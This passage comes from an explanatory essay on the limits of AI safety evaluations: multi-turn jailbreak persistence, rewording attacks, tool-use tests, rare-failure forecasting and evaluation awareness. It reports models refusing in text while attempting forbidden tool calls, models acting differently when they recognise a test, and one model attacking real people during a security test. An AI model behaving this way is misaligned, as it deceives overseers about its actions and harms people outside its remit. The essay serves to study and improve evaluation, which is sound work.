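A model's use can also change while its weights stay the same. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second language model play a user who persisted with a harmful request. They tested three open models on two requests and used a classifier to label every response. Across the six combinations, 85% to 100% of first responses were safe. The range fell to 38% to 61% by turn 11 and 15% to 44% by turn 101. Two requests are too few to estimate how often ordinary conversations produce unsafe responses, but the drop is far larger than any margin a developer would plausibly add to a surrogate fitted on first responses.

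*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that doing ordinary work earlier in a session made *agents* (models that carry out tasks with software tools) respond more safely to a later harmful request. A surrogate fitted to the start of a session could therefore overestimate the risk later on and cause needless rejections.

Single-response scores are still somewhat useful for comparing models. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between scores on single requests and scores on conversations. But GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place on single requests to first in conversations, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A developer who ran the full test only on the models with the best single-response scores could have discarded the model that was safest in conversation.

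Even rewording a request can change how likely a model is to respond harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, but a large user population will try many more than 25.

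Tool use changes what counts as harm, because a model can refuse in words and still carry out the action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and law, and varied the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Fixed rules determined whether a model had tried to access forbidden data. The table gives the share of runs in which the model made no forbidden tool call, for scenarios that pushed it towards one.

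| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions added | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

When tool use was encouraged, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 runs, but it had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. A surrogate that scores only the text would pass all 266. Adding safety instructions reduced such contradictions, but 219 remained across the six models.

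Claude's lead in the table comes mostly from using tools less. It made no tool calls in 74% of neutral runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek, and a run without any calls counts as safe. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe in 11% to 24%. If a product requires the model to use tools, the 80% score will not apply. DeepSeek's score improved, oddly, when the instructions encouraged tool use, because it then made fewer calls.

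A tool-use benchmark is not sufficient evidence either, because *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The best warning sign is a difference in harm rates between settings in the developer's own tests. If the rate at turn 11 or in tool calls clearly differs from the rate in single responses, the surrogate needs separate data for each setting.

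### Rare failures at deployment scale

If a model produces a catastrophic response once in a million uses, a full test of 3,000 responses has only a 0.3% chance of containing one. Over 100 million uses, the developer should expect about 100. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in testing, the developer would need three million judgments, at a cost of $15 million.

A model that meets a harm-rate limit of 0.1% can still produce 100,000 harmful responses in 100 million uses, and the limit counts a mild insult the same as usable instructions for a weapon. Severe failures need their own, much lower limit, which sampling alone can't verify.

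Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from small tests. A prompt that produces a refusal today might produce dangerous instructions on the 10,000th attempt, so its *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response shows the behaviour, carries more information than a single pass or fail. Their method works as follows:

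1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest p among n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the method assumes the one named after Emil Gumbel. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, if the top 1% of prompts have a p of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000, the factor is 2/3:

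| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 100 million (forecast) | 30% |

The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the second measurement had been 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the maximum for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time. But the Jones method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average also covers all test sizes, the 28% of forecasts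 that weren't within a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

This accuracy is high enough to help decide which candidates to examine more closely, but too low to justify accepting one. Three limits further weaken the method as a safety guarantee. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, but a model can convey the same information in many ways. The simulated deployments had at most 500,000 prompts, far fewer than 100 million. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and did not test what happens when users' prompts differ.

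Angell and colleagues address the first limit by estimating the chance of any harmful response. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when it answered each once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts, so testing a single response per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully.

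At this scale, even rare errors by the judge model can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to produce harm at least once in 10,000 attempts, even if none did. The judge did not make errors at that rate for every model, since Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9%, but human checks of the rare flagged responses would be worthwhile.

Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst case on unseen prompts, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. Because they split the rewordings at random, most of the unseen prompts closely resembled prompts in the 30%. The result shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it works for new kinds of request.

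Fitting the shape of a tail to few data can also produce errors that are hard to detect. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared toxicity scores from a model with and without added noise. With 2,000 prompts, a standard measure of tail heaviness differed by 0.28 between the two, yet the fit passed a statistical test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Jones and colleagues assume a tail shape instead of estimating it, which avoids this estimation noise, but their forecast will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

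A developer can look for such errors before deployment by making a forecast from 300 of 3,000 test prompts and comparing it with the results on the other 2,700. A miss would be a reason to distrust the longer forecast, but a success tests only one of the many orders of magnitude that the longer forecast spans. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that forecasts from a small set of tasks match the risk on a larger one. Because the forecast is then a training target, the developer would need to check it on tasks not used in training.

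### When the model recognises the test

Even the full test may measure the wrong behaviour, because a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. Monitoring the model in real use could reveal the difference. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests suggest several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

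A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. An Anthropic audit, quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looked for cases where recognition did change behaviour. Internal measurements linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

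It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. The scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, but their absolute level was off, and a limit such as 0.1% depends on that level.

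A surrogate fitted to these results reproduces their error. If a model's harm rate is 0.05% in tests and 0.15% in use, a perfect surrogate for the test will predict 0.05%. The error can also differ between candidates. Suppose two candidates both have a harm rate of 0.1% in use and never cause harm when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 40% of tests and the second 96%, they score 0.06% and 0.004%. The surrogate would predict that whatever changed between them makes the model 15 times safer, and it would steer later training in that direction. This difference remains even if both candidates get the same prompts.

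In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against discarding bad behaviour just because the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. They investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test at AISI, attempted an attack on real people outside the test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Removing such cases from the surrogate's data would make the surrogate overestimate the model's safety.

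### Wider tests, refitting and drift checks

Broader test sets address all these failures most directly, but they either cost more or support only a looser limit. Suppose a developer wants to cover single responses, long conversations, tool use, harmless questions and other languages. Supporting a limit of 0.1% in each takes 15,000 clean judgments, which cost $75,000, or more if raters have to read long conversations. Dividing 3,000 judgments equally among the five would support a limit of only 0.5% in each.

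Real use can supply settings that test designers did not think of. OpenAI replays a fixed set of de-identified user conversations and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, another model simulates the tools' responses from recorded data. This makes comparisons fairer and removes some of the artificial cues that help models recognise tests, although OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal the simulation. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for new failures and turns confirmed ones into permanent tests. It gives no figures in this account for how many failures these additions catch before deployment.

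*Drift checks* show when old test results no longer apply. The cheapest count how often each type of input occurs and need no harm labels. Suppose the harm rate is 0.05% in short conversations and 0.5% in long ones. If long conversations make up 2% of use, the overall rate is 0.059%. If their share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to 0.14%, above a limit of 0.1%, although the model has not changed. A sample of 10,000 conversations estimates a 2% share to within about 0.3 percentage points, so the developer would notice the growth long before it reached 20%. The developer can then reweight the existing test results to match the new mix.

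Reweighting fails if harm within a group changes, or if a new kind of use doesn't fit any group. Developers should therefore also retest after adding a tool or rewriting a system prompt, because wording alone moved safe behaviour by 21 to 57 points in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. This monitoring can only detect changes in the kinds of failure the monitors recognise.

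A small set of fresh human labels can show whether the surrogate needs refitting. Labelling 300 responses from a new setting costs $1,500. If the surrogate correctly predicts a harm rate of 0.1% there, the sample should contain 0.3 harmful responses on average, and three or more only 0.4% of the time. Finding three is therefore strong evidence against the surrogate. Finding none supports only an upper limit of 1% on the harm rate, so this check can expose a large error but can't confirm that the model is safe in the new setting.

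These replies have more support in principle than in experiments. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and recommends test sets that change over time and results tied to an exact model version, but it did not test whether these measures prevent false acceptances. The work on emergent misalignment, long conversations and tool calls measures how safety changes, but does not fit a surrogate before the change and refit it afterwards. It is therefore still unknown how many new labels a refit would need and how long the refitted surrogate would stay accurate.
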